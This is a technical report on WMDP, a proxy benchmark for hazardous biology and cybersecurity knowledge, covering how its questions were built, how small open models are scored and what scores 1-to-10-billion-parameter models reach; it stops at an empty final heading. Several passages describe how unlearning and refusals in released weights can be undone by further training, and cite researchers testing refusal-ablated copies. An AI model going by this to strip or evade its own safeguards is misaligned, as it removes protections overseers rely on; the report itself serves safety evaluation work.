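# Hazardous-knowledge benchmark scores of small open language models, by parameter count

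## What the WMDP benchmark measures and which models count as small

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers use it to estimate how much a language model knows that would be useful in a biological, digital or chemical attack. It is called a proxy because it tests knowledge close to the most dangerous facts, but not those facts themselves. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio and about twenty other organisations introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024).

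Every WMDP question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Researchers usually report separate scores for the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) and the cybersecurity questions (WMDP-Cyber). This report covers small models that anyone can download and run, with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Why the scores of small models matter

Most people use the strongest models through a website or an app, while the model stays on the company's servers. The company can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the trained parameters), and anyone who downloads them has the whole model. The developer can later take the file down, but it has no control over copies that people have already downloaded.

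Safeguards inside the model file do not help much either, because users can remove them by retraining the model. Li and colleagues saw this with their own method of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. After they applied it to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost performance. They had designed the method for models that stay on a company's servers, and they say it does not solve the problem for released weights. They also suggest serving an edited model to the public and the full one to approved researchers, but this too requires a server that someone controls.

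Small models also run on ordinary hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page describes two models that work completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer about the size of a bank card. When a model runs offline on its user's own phone, no provider sees the questions. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google announced a version of the smaller of the two Gemma models for the chip in its Pixel phones. VentureBeat quotes a developer who runs models from Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 series on an M1 MacBook Air, a laptop that Apple launched in 2020. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares 39 models small enough for a phone.

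Measuring a small model's knowledge is most useful before release, and an inexpensive public test with automatic scoring is an obvious way to do it.

### How the questions came about

Before 2024, the large AI companies ran their own tests for hazardous abilities, mostly in private and on a handful of scenarios. Outsiders could neither repeat those tests nor use them to develop safeguards. Li and colleagues designed WMDP as a public test that would measure hazardous knowledge and give unlearning researchers a target. The question writers kept mainly to offensive knowledge, because if the test had also covered topics such as laboratory safety procedures, researchers would have had reason to erase knowledge that protects people. WMDP is therefore deliberately unrepresentative of biology and computer security as a whole.

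Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, or around $50 a question. They started from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might proceed and where a language model could help. From these they worked out what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

The biology threat model starts with an initial idea and continues through a cycle of designing, building and testing. The questions cover virology that has both medical and harmful uses, the history of biological weapons, several branches of genetic engineering, and access to materials. Some test the practical knowledge needed when an experiment goes wrong.

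The cybersecurity questions cover four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding weaknesses and preparing tools, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. A further 271 questions test background knowledge. Information gathering gets 20 questions, while the second stage gets 1,242 of the 1,987 because Li and colleagues consider it often the hardest part of an attack and one where language models could help a good deal. Many of those 1,242 questions require the model to interpret code or a record of network traffic. A model that knows the relevant facts can still fail these if it reads code poorly, so WMDP-Cyber is less purely a test of recall than WMDP-Bio.

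Chemistry is the smallest part of the benchmark, with questions on the properties, sourcing, preparation, transport and use of dangerous substances. Li and colleagues tested models on it but left it out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure the safety gain would justify the damage to ordinary chemistry knowledge. The scores compiled here also exclude chemistry.

Why not ask about the dangerous facts directly? Because a public list of the most dangerous facts, with correct answers marked, would be a gift to an attacker. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general knowledge that any model should keep, the most hazardous knowledge, which nobody should publish, and a band in between. WMDP questions come from that middle band, and they stand in one of three relations to the top level:

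- A precursor is something a person would have to learn first. Much of the biology works this way, with questions about an earlier line of research that leads towards the hazardous one.
- A neighbour comes from the same topic but lies on the safer side of the line. This suits parts of chemistry, where one topic can hold both harmless and very sensitive questions.
- A component is one part of a larger whole. An attack program has several parts, and a question can deal with one of them.

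WMDP is based on the assumption that a model without the knowledge in the middle band will also lack most of the more hazardous knowledge above it. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't conclude from a high score that a model could help one, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows.

Even middle-band questions can reveal sensitive information, so Li and colleagues screened them in several stages. Experts first flagged any question they judged sensitive, and every flagged question was dropped immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, where two more specialists checked each question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers then helped to check the whole set against US export controls, which restrict the publication of some technical information as well as the shipping of goods.

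The question set has changed since its first release, which matters when compiling scores. The Center for AI Safety's original announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 questions. The project's update notes, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, record two revisions. On 8 March 2024, the maintainers fixed an error in how they had shuffled the answer options in the cybersecurity part. On 23 April, they repaired text formatting and removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long to process conveniently. They also removed biology questions with too little potential for harm, which people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out.

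| Part | First release | After April 2024 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

About one in six biology questions was removed, and these were the more innocuous ones. WMDP-Bio scores from March 2024 and May 2024 therefore come from different tests and should not share a column without a warning. The question file has not changed since 27 April 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models and data.

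All the questions have the same form. Here is an invented one on a harmless subject, of the troubleshooting kind:

> A cyclist fits a new chain. It slips under hard pedalling, but only on the rear sprocket the cyclist uses most. What is the most likely cause?
>
> A. The teeth of that sprocket have worn down.
> B. The new chain is one link too long.
> C. The rear wheel is slightly out of true.
> D. The chain needs more oil.

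The answer is A. Someone who has never repaired a bicycle might rule out one or two options by common sense and guess among the rest, and a language model can do the same. In the standard set-up, the software checks which of the four letters the model rates as the most probable next piece of text, and the model writes no explanation.

### MMLU, the general yardstick

A WMDP score is hard to interpret on its own. A model might do well because its training data included many virology papers, or because it has broad general knowledge. Researchers usually use MMLU to measure general knowledge and tell these apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the benchmark; its first author, Dan Hendrycks, is also the last author of the WMDP paper. MMLU covers 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and professional fields. University students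 collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. The test set contains 14,079 questions. Of the rest, five per subject serve as worked examples and most are for tuning.

MMLU and WMDP both use four-option questions, so random guessing should score about 25% on either, and the same software can run both. Their scores are therefore easy to compare, but they are not fully independent because some MMLU subjects are close to those in WMDP. Li and colleagues used four of them (virology, college biology, computer security and college computer science) to check whether unlearning had damaged knowledge close to what it was meant to remove.

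In the model card (the developer's own data sheet) for its Gemma 4 models, Google DeepMind reports results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and on MMMLU, a translated version, but not on MMLU itself. Anyone who wants an MMLU score for a new small model may therefore have to run the test. An MMLU-Pro score is not a substitute, because the questions are harder and random guessing gives a lower score.

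### Counting parameters

Parameter count is the natural way to define a "small" model, but in practice three things make that count ambiguous.

Some developers include the embedding table in a model's parameter count, and others leave it out. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in this table, which holds a list of numbers for it. The size of the table is the number of tokens in the vocabulary multiplied by the length of each list. With Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and, for illustration, 2,000 numbers per token, the table has about 520 million parameters. That is about half the total in a model of 1 billion parameters, but less than 2% in a model of 30 billion.

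The E in Gemma 4 E2B and E4B stands for "effective", a naming convention from Google's 2025 Gemma 3n series. Google DeepMind lists E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total, and E4B at 4.5 billion effective and 8 billion in total. The totals are larger because every layer of the network has its own small embedding for every token. E2B has 35 layers, so its extra 2.8 billion parameters come to about 300 numbers per token per layer. The model looks these numbers up and does little arithmetic with them, which keeps it fast. They still take up space, and Google tells developers to expect the models to need more memory than the effective count suggests.

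Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to classify by size, because they send each token through only a few of their many parallel blocks, called experts. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on, so 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active for any one token. It runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but it can draw on the knowledge in all its experts, because each token may use different ones.

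This report measures model size by total parameters, including embeddings and inactive experts. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) describes an Alibaba model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, that outperforms Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic flagship model. Counting only active parameters would classify it as small and make any comparison between small models and the frontier meaningless. Total parameters also suit a test of stored knowledge better, since a model can draw on any of its parameters to answer. This method puts Gemma E4B at a slight disadvantage because it groups the model with ordinary 8-billion-parameter models, although barely more than half of E4B's parameters do the main computation.

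Whether a model fits on a phone depends on the precision of its weights as well as its parameter count. Its file size in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions, times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often save memory by storing weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model stored at about 1.1 bits per parameter, which shrinks it from 54 gigabytes to 3.9, within the memory budget of an iPhone 17 Pro. Artificial Analysis defines "small" as whatever fits into 8 gigabytes after quantization. That rule is sensible for someone buying a phone but awkward for a table of scores, because the same model could be small in one version and large in another, and the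 set of small models would grow as compression improves. Still, the range of 1 to 10 billion parameters no longer covers every model that fits on a phone.

### The four model families

Four families supply most of the familiar small open models: Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google DeepMind, Phi from Microsoft and Qwen from Alibaba.

| Family | Small releases | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2, 3.2 and 8.0 billion |
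| Gemma | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 5.1 and 8 billion |
| Phi | Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B | about 2, 4 and 9 billion |

The Llama models in the table date from 2024 and Phi-4-mini from February 2025. Google released the Gemma models E2B and E4B in April 2026 and a 12-billion-parameter model, just above the size range, in June, according to Gangwar's *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (2026). Qwen3.5 also has a 0.8-billion-parameter model, just below the range. Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen3.8, but the models it open-sourced in August 2026 were much larger, at 27 billion and 125 billion parameters, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026).

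Many of these models come in two versions. The base model has only been pretrained to predict text. The instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Google calls this second kind "instruction-tuned", while Qwen calls its version of Qwen3.5-4B "post-trained". The two versions can score differently on the same questions, so a score should be reported with the version it came from.

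Names can mislead in other ways, and researchers often score models other than the ones people are downloading. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a paper on unlearning, tests its method on Zephyr-7B and on a model it calls Phi-1.5B. Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had already used in 2024, is a version of Mistral-7B and belongs to none of the four families. Phi-1.5B is evidently Microsoft's Phi-1.5 from 2023, which has 1.3 billion parameters; the 1.5 is a version number.

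## How a score is produced and how far it can be trusted to repeat

To produce a WMDP score, someone chooses a model file, and a program presents each question as text, converts the model's output to a letter, and compares that letter with the answer key. The score is the share of questions where the letters match. Almost every step involves a choice, and some of these choices change a small model's score by five points or more.

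The usual program for producing these scores is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI. Li and colleagues used it to give every model the same prompts, and the project notes on Ecosyste.ms list the version they used as 0.4.2. By May 2026 the software had reached version 0.4.12 (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026).

### One run from start to finish

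The first choice is which model file to test. The score depends on the precision of the weights as well as on whether the model is the base or instruct version. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-1.7B to fewer and fewer bits and tested it on 1,200 questions from four multiple-choice tests, one of them MMLU. Compared with 16 bits, the score fell by less than half a point at 8 bits and not at all at 6. It fell by 5.6 points at 4 bits, and at 3 bits it was 26.6%, barely better than guessing. They used the simplest rounding method, and better ones reduce the score less at 3 and 4 bits. Even so, a score from a 4-bit copy should not appear under the model's name without the precision.

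Next, the harness lays out the question. Li and colleagues used its default layout for both WMDP and MMLU, with no worked examples beforehand. With an invented question, it looks like this:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about baking.
>
> A loaf rises well before baking but collapses in the oven. What is the most likely cause?
> A. The dough rose for too long.
> B. The oven was too hot.
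> C. The flour was too fresh.
> D. The dough had too little yeast.
> Answer:

The text stops there, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose A gets 46%, B 12%, C 9% and D 5%, while the other 28% goes to tokens such as "The". The harness compares only the four letters, takes A as the answer and counts it as correct. The score is the fraction of all 1,273 biology or 1,987 cybersecurity questions answered correctly. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* describes a second accuracy figure, adjusted for answer length. On WMDP the two figures should agree, because every answer is one letter long.

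Saying that a model was run in lm-evaluation-harness does not fully describe how its score was produced. The harness's *Prompt Formats* describes four built-in layouts, which users can switch between on the command line. In one, the model never sees the answer options, and the harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In two others, the model writes its answer.

### Reading the letters or reading the text

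Inspect Evals' *WMDP* is a version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It has the same 3,668 questions, but the model is prompted to write "ANSWER:" and a letter, which a program then looks for in the response. This is closer to how people use a chat model, and it also works for models whose owners don't release token probabilities.

The letter method always returns an answer, even from a base model that can't follow instructions. But a chat model may be about to begin with "Sure, let me explain" instead of a letter, and then the letter it ranks highest may not match the answer it would go on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter method with reading the model's written answer on MMLU. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave different answers on 51% of questions, and the written answers scored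 41.0%, compared with 34.9% for the letter method. For an instruct version of Mistral 7B, they disagreed on 10% of questions, and the scores were 0.4 points apart. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally did better for instruct models.

When a model answers in text, a program has to find the letter it chose. Wang and colleagues tested ways of doing this on answers to opinion surveys, and found that simple string matching was right 55% of the time and a model trained for the task 99%. Careful rules can also do well when models follow the answer format. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes rules that failed to find a letter in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses. It also reports that a language model was tried as the judge and dropped because it marked too many wrong answers as correct.

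Small models are less reliable at following instructions about answer format. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a test in which models had to put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. For the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 13% of the English responses and 98% of the Korean ones, and it counted all of these as wrong. Even the English failure rate would lower a score of 60% to 52% if the failures occurred at random.

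The letter method is the better default for a table of knowledge scores because it treats base and instruct models alike. For an instruct model, it is worth trying both methods on a few hundred questions. If they often disagree, the table needs a note about the disagreement.

### What moves the score

*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes tests of several prompt changes on Llama 3.1 8B. The table combines the results with those from Khan and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

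| Change | Model | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the space before the answer letter as part of the letter's token | Llama 3.1 8B | +2.5 points |
| Add five worked examples | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 points |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | +6.2 points |
| Put the options before the question | Llama 3.1 8B | −15.9 points |
| Average over four option orders | Qwen3-1.7B | +3.8 points |
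| Read letters instead of text | Llama 2 7B chat | −6.1 points |

All the rows are for MMLU except the one on option order, which covers Khan and colleagues' four tests. WMDP scores may be affected differently, but WMDP uses the same kind of question.

The first row concerns which token the software looks up for each answer, a detail few people would think to report. Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, and software can look up either. The harness puts a space before the answer by default, which usually selects the token with the space. The choice made almost no difference to Mistral 7B, so no fixed correction would convert old scores into new ones.

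**Chat templates.** A chat template adds markers to the prompt that show where each message starts and ends. Developers train instruct models on conversations with these markers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports lower accuracy with the template on all six models in the study, usually by a substantial amount. One plausible reason is that the template makes the model start a reply, and replies often don't start with the letter of an answer choice.

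Evaluators can write the first words of the model's reply so that a permitted answer comes naturally next. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, in an experiment where nine models had to forecast how many readers would answer a question correctly. The typical probability of the permitted answers rose from below one half to above it on all nine. lm-evaluation-harness has a setting for such an opening, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*.

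Worked examples at the top of the prompt show the model what an answer looks like, but they can also make its score depend more on where the correct answer is placed. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then under B, and so on, and compared the four scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 15.3 points without examples and 56.9 points with five. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was between 6 and 7 points in both cases. The researchers suggest that the examples themselves add bias, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters.

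**Option order.** Khan and colleagues showed Qwen3-1.7B each question with its options in eight different orders, and it changed its answer at least once on 55% of questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, also shows larger effects of option order in smaller models. The WMDP file has one fixed order, so a repeat run won't reveal this sensitivity. The shuffling error in the first cybersecurity questions was worth fixing because, if too many correct answers fall under one letter, a model that favours that letter gains points without knowing the answers.

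To correct for a model's preference for certain answer letters, evaluators can ask each question four times, moving the options along one place each time, and average each option's probabilities. Every option then appears once under every letter, so most of the preference cancels out. The run takes four times as long, and its score is not comparable with one from a single ordering.

**Refusals** matter more for WMDP than for most tests, because developers train instruct models to turn down requests about weapons and hacking. The letter method does not detect refusals, since it compares the four letters whatever the model was about to write. A text parser normally counts them as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues saw this even on MMLU, where the chat version of Llama 2 7B refused every question in the moral scenarios subject.

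Refusing lowers a model's score more than ignorance does, because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of its answers right, while one that refuses gets none. If a model would score 60% but refuses one question in five regardless of difficulty, it scores 48%. The 12-point drop comes from refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, which matters especially for an open-weight model because its users can train the refusals away.

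**Written reasoning.** In the standard WMDP run, the model's first token is its answer, so it cannot write out any reasoning first. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score more than any other change in the table, and in Li, Li and colleagues' test it cut Qwen3-1.7B's position gap to 5.1 points. It might help more on WMDP-Cyber, where many questions involve reading code, than on WMDP-Bio. Such a gain brings the score closer to what a user could get out of the model, but it isn't new knowledge.

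The set-up still needs care. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises the harness's chat version of MMLU-Pro for putting "Let's think step by step" in the user's message, although Qwen3 models reason in a marked-off part of the reply. Since July 2025 the harness has had a setting that removes this reasoning before looking for the answer.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly documented score has a margin of error, because the question writers could have written other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set of questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

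√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For the two parts of WMDP, this gives:

- **60% on WMDP-Bio:** √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,273) = 0.0137, so the margin is about 2.7 points either way.
- **40% on WMDP-Cyber:** √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,987) = 0.0110, so the margin is about 2.2 points either way.

This margin is a poor guide to whether someone else will get the same score. With the letter method, the same file, prompt and software should give almost exactly the same score every time. But a different prompt can change the score by more than the margin, as the table shows, and the formula does not include that variation.

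The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If several of them come from the same paper or the same piece of code, a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, and the test contains less information than its length suggests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for WMDP-Bio, the margin of 2.7 points should be between 4.5 and 6.7.

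Generated answers add more noise when the model picks its words partly at random. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes variance.

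### Comparing two models

Suppose model X gets 802 of the 1,273 biology questions right (63.0%) and model Y gets 764 (60.0%). If the two results are treated as separate, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so it could easily be chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and many of these are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't help show which model is better. Suppose exactly one model is right on 302 questions, X on 170 and Y on 132. If the models were equally good, each should win about 151, give or take 17. X's 170 is just outside that range, so the difference is probably real. This is McNemar's test, which *Mind the Gap* also uses to compare prompts. The margin on the difference falls from 3.8 points to 2.7.

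A paired comparison requires each model's answer to every question, but published tables usually give only totals. Anyone who compiles scores from different sources therefore has to use the wider margin of error for unpaired scores.

Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models four times out of five, assuming each question earns partial credit according to the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. With right-or-wrong marking and the same correlation of 0.5 between the models, the smallest difference that can be detected as reliably is about 3.8 points on WMDP-Bio and about 3.1 points on WMDP-Cyber.

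### Correcting for guessing

Because guessing alone gets 25%, raw scores make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. The chance-corrected score removes this effect. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k) / 4

Solving for k gives k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75, or (accuracy − 25) / 75 with accuracy in percent. A score of 60% becomes 46.7%, and 40% becomes 20%, so the weaker model's score drops from two-thirds of the stronger one's to less than half. The margin of error grows by a third, so 2.7 points becomes 3.6.

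The corrected score can differ from the share of answers a model knows. A model that can always rule out two wrong options and then guesses will get 50%, which corrects to 33%, although it doesn't know a single answer for certain. The formula also doesn't correct for questions a model can answer from clues in the wording. It doesn't suit text answers with many refusals, because a refusal earns nothing, while the formula assumes that an unknown answer earns a quarter of a point on average.

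### Recognising a failed run

A broken set-up still produces a score, and on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark a low score looks reassuring even when the set-up caused it. A few checks catch most of these failures.

Random guessing should score between 22.6% and 27.4% on WMDP-Bio, and between 23.1% and 26.9% on WMDP-Cyber, 95 times out of 100. A score clearly below the range for its benchmark usually means something is systematically wrong. For example, if the answer key is shifted by one option, a model that should get 60% will get about 13%, because its wrong answers, the other 40%, are spread over three options.

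The next check is to count how often the model gives each letter. If it answers C almost every time, its answers reflect the prompt. After Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a sample question with the answer "C", the letter method returned C about 85% of the time on the opinion questions that followed. A model with this kind of bias may still have the knowledge being tested. Khan and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B strongly favoured some letters and scored 35.1%, but averaging over four option orders raised its score to 47.8%.

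The sum of the four letters' probabilities is also a useful check. In the baking example it came to 72%, close to the 73% that Khan and colleagues measured for Qwen3-1.7B at full precision. Guo and colleagues treat a typical total below 50% as a warning that the model was about to write something else. A high total does not mean the answers are correct. For text answers, the equivalent check is the share of responses with no readable letter, with refusals counted separately.

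A final check is to run MMLU in the same set-up. If a model does badly on WMDP and also falls far below its known MMLU score, the set-up is the first thing to examine. If its MMLU score is normal, the low WMDP score is more likely to be real.

### What to report with a score

The entries below are for an invented model. Each one records something that can change the score or that a reader needs in order to check the score.

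| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-4B, instruct version, with the exact revision of the file |
| Precision | 16-bit weights |
| Questions | WMDP-Bio, as revised in April 2024, all 1,273 questions |
| Software | Language Model Evaluation Harness 0.4.12, with the version number of the task |
| Prompt | Default layout, no chat template, no worked examples, options in file order |
| Answer method | Most probable of the four letters, no written reasoning |
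| Result | 60.0%, standard error 1.4 points, chance-corrected 46.7% |
| Letters chosen | A 27%, B 24%, C 25%, D 24% |
| Probability on the four letters | 81% on the median question |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Not applicable to the letter method; otherwise the share of each |
| Answers by question | A file with the letter chosen for each question, so that others can run a paired test |

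## Biology and cybersecurity scores of models from 1 to 10 billion parameters

The small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models released in the second half of 2024 score between 55% and 75% on WMDP-Bio and between 34% and 53% on WMDP-Cyber. Scores for newer small models are very hard to find, which is the main weakness of the tables below.

### Where the figures come from

Developers rarely publish WMDP scores. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta generally gives no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 includes a short safety evaluation, but it measures how readily the models comply with requests about matters such as crime and fraud, not their hazardous knowledge.

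Most published scores come from unlearning papers. Researchers who want to remove hazardous knowledge have to measure the model first, so their results tables usually start with a row for the original model. For WMDP, this row gives the score of the model anyone can download. *ICCU* (2026) explains that WMDP needs no preliminary training because ordinary training data already contains much of the knowledge. On some other unlearning benchmarks, researchers first train the model on invented facts, so the same row would not be useful here.

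The drawback is that unlearning researchers choose models for convenience. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses Zephyr-7B because earlier papers did, which lets it copy their results for comparison. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B because other groups had already published sparse autoencoders (tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features) for those models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still tests Llama 3 8B, a model from April 2024.

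A limited search found no WMDP scores for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from Phi-3.5, Gemma 3, Qwen3 or later releases in those families, though papers or model cards that the search missed may contain some. These newer models are not hard to test. For example, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the language knowledge behind early reading lessons, reports testing 119 models in English. The two highest scores below 10 billion parameters were 91.7% for Qwen3.5 9B and 73.0% for Gemma 4 E2B.

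Two sources cover many models with one method, so they are the most useful for comparing sizes. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families from half a billion parameters up. They used the letter method, so a refusal could not count as a mistake. They also tested copies with weights edited to stop refusals. On the small models, this changed the scores by at most two points, so refusals probably had little effect on the original scores.

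The other source, *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), has a table of 78 general-purpose models and follows Li and colleagues' method.

### The scores

The first table covers the 2024 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, plus Zephyr-7B, the small model Li and colleagues started with. Parameters are in billions, scores in percent, and empty cells mark missing figures.

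| Model | Released | Parameters | Version | Bio | Cyber | MMLU | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sep 2024 | 1.2 | Instruct | 57 | 36 | | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Sep 2024 | 1.5 | Instruct | 67 | 41 | | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jul 2024 | 2.6 | Base, by name | 55.3 | 33.9 | 46.3 | Half the questions | Ashuach and colleagues |
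| Llama 3.2 3B | Sep 2024 | 3.2 | Instruct | 66 | 40 | | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sep 2024 | 3.2 | Base, by name | 62.3 | 39.5 | 55.3 | | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| Zephyr-7B | Oct 2023 | 7.2 | Instruct | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | Letter | Li and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | Oct 2023 | 7.2 | Instruct | 64.5 | 44.6 | 60.2 | | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sep 2024 | 7.6 | Instruct | 75 | 53 | | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
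| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 8.0 | Instruct | 73 | 46 | | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 8.0 | Base, by name | 69.8 | 44.2 | 66.3 | | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 8.0 | Base, by name | 68.3 | 41.0 | 61.2 | Half the questions | Ashuach and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | Jun 2024 | 9.2 | | | 58 | | Own procedure | *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* |

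The rows without a method come from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), and the Gemma 2 9B score comes from *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026). "Base, by name" means that the paper gives the model's name without "Instruct", which is how developers usually label the base version. Dombrowski and colleagues round their scores to whole points.

The second table shows a selection of the 78 models. They are older than the models in the first table, but they were all scored with the same method, and they include the Phi models that the first table lacks. There is no MMLU column because the source gives a general "utility" score instead of an MMLU average.

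| Model | Released | Parameters | Version | Bio | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Sep 2023 | 1.3 | Base | 52.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | Feb 2024 | 1.8 | Instruct | 45.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Apr 2024 | 2.5 | Instruct | 48.8 | 35.3 |
| Phi-2 | Dec 2023 | 2.7 | Base | 60.3 | 37.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, 4K | Apr 2024 | 3.8 | Instruct | 67.8 | 45.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, 128K | Apr 2024 | 3.8 | Instruct | 64.1 | 40.5 |
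| Qwen1.5 4B | Feb 2024 | 4.0 | Instruct | 59.1 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 6.7 | Instruct | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Oct 2023 | 7.2 | Instruct | 64.2 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 7.2 | Instruct | 67.6 | 41.6 |
| Phi-3-small, 8K | May 2024 | 7.4 | Instruct | 73.4 | 44.6 |
| Phi-3-small, 128K | May 2024 | 7.4 | Instruct | 70.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Feb 2024 | 7.7 | Instruct | 62.1 | 42.3 |
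| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 8.0 | Instruct | 72.9 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Apr 2024 | 8.5 | Instruct | 66.4 | 40.6 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | May 2024 | 8.8 | Instruct | 66.5 | 48.0 |

The labels 4K, 8K and 128K give the length of text a Phi model can take in, in thousands of tokens.

The chemistry questions these 78 models answered came from the revised WMDP set, and the other questions most likely did too. The paper's date and question count do not settle which version it used. It appeared in June 2024, two months after the revision, but elsewhere it counts 3,968 WMDP questions, which matches neither the first release (4,157) nor the revised set (3,668). Phi-2, however, scored 42.4% in chemistry, which is 173 of the revised set's 408 questions. The first release had 412 chemistry questions, and no whole number of correct answers gives 42.4% of that, since 174 is 42.2% and 175 is 42.5%.

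### Where sources disagree

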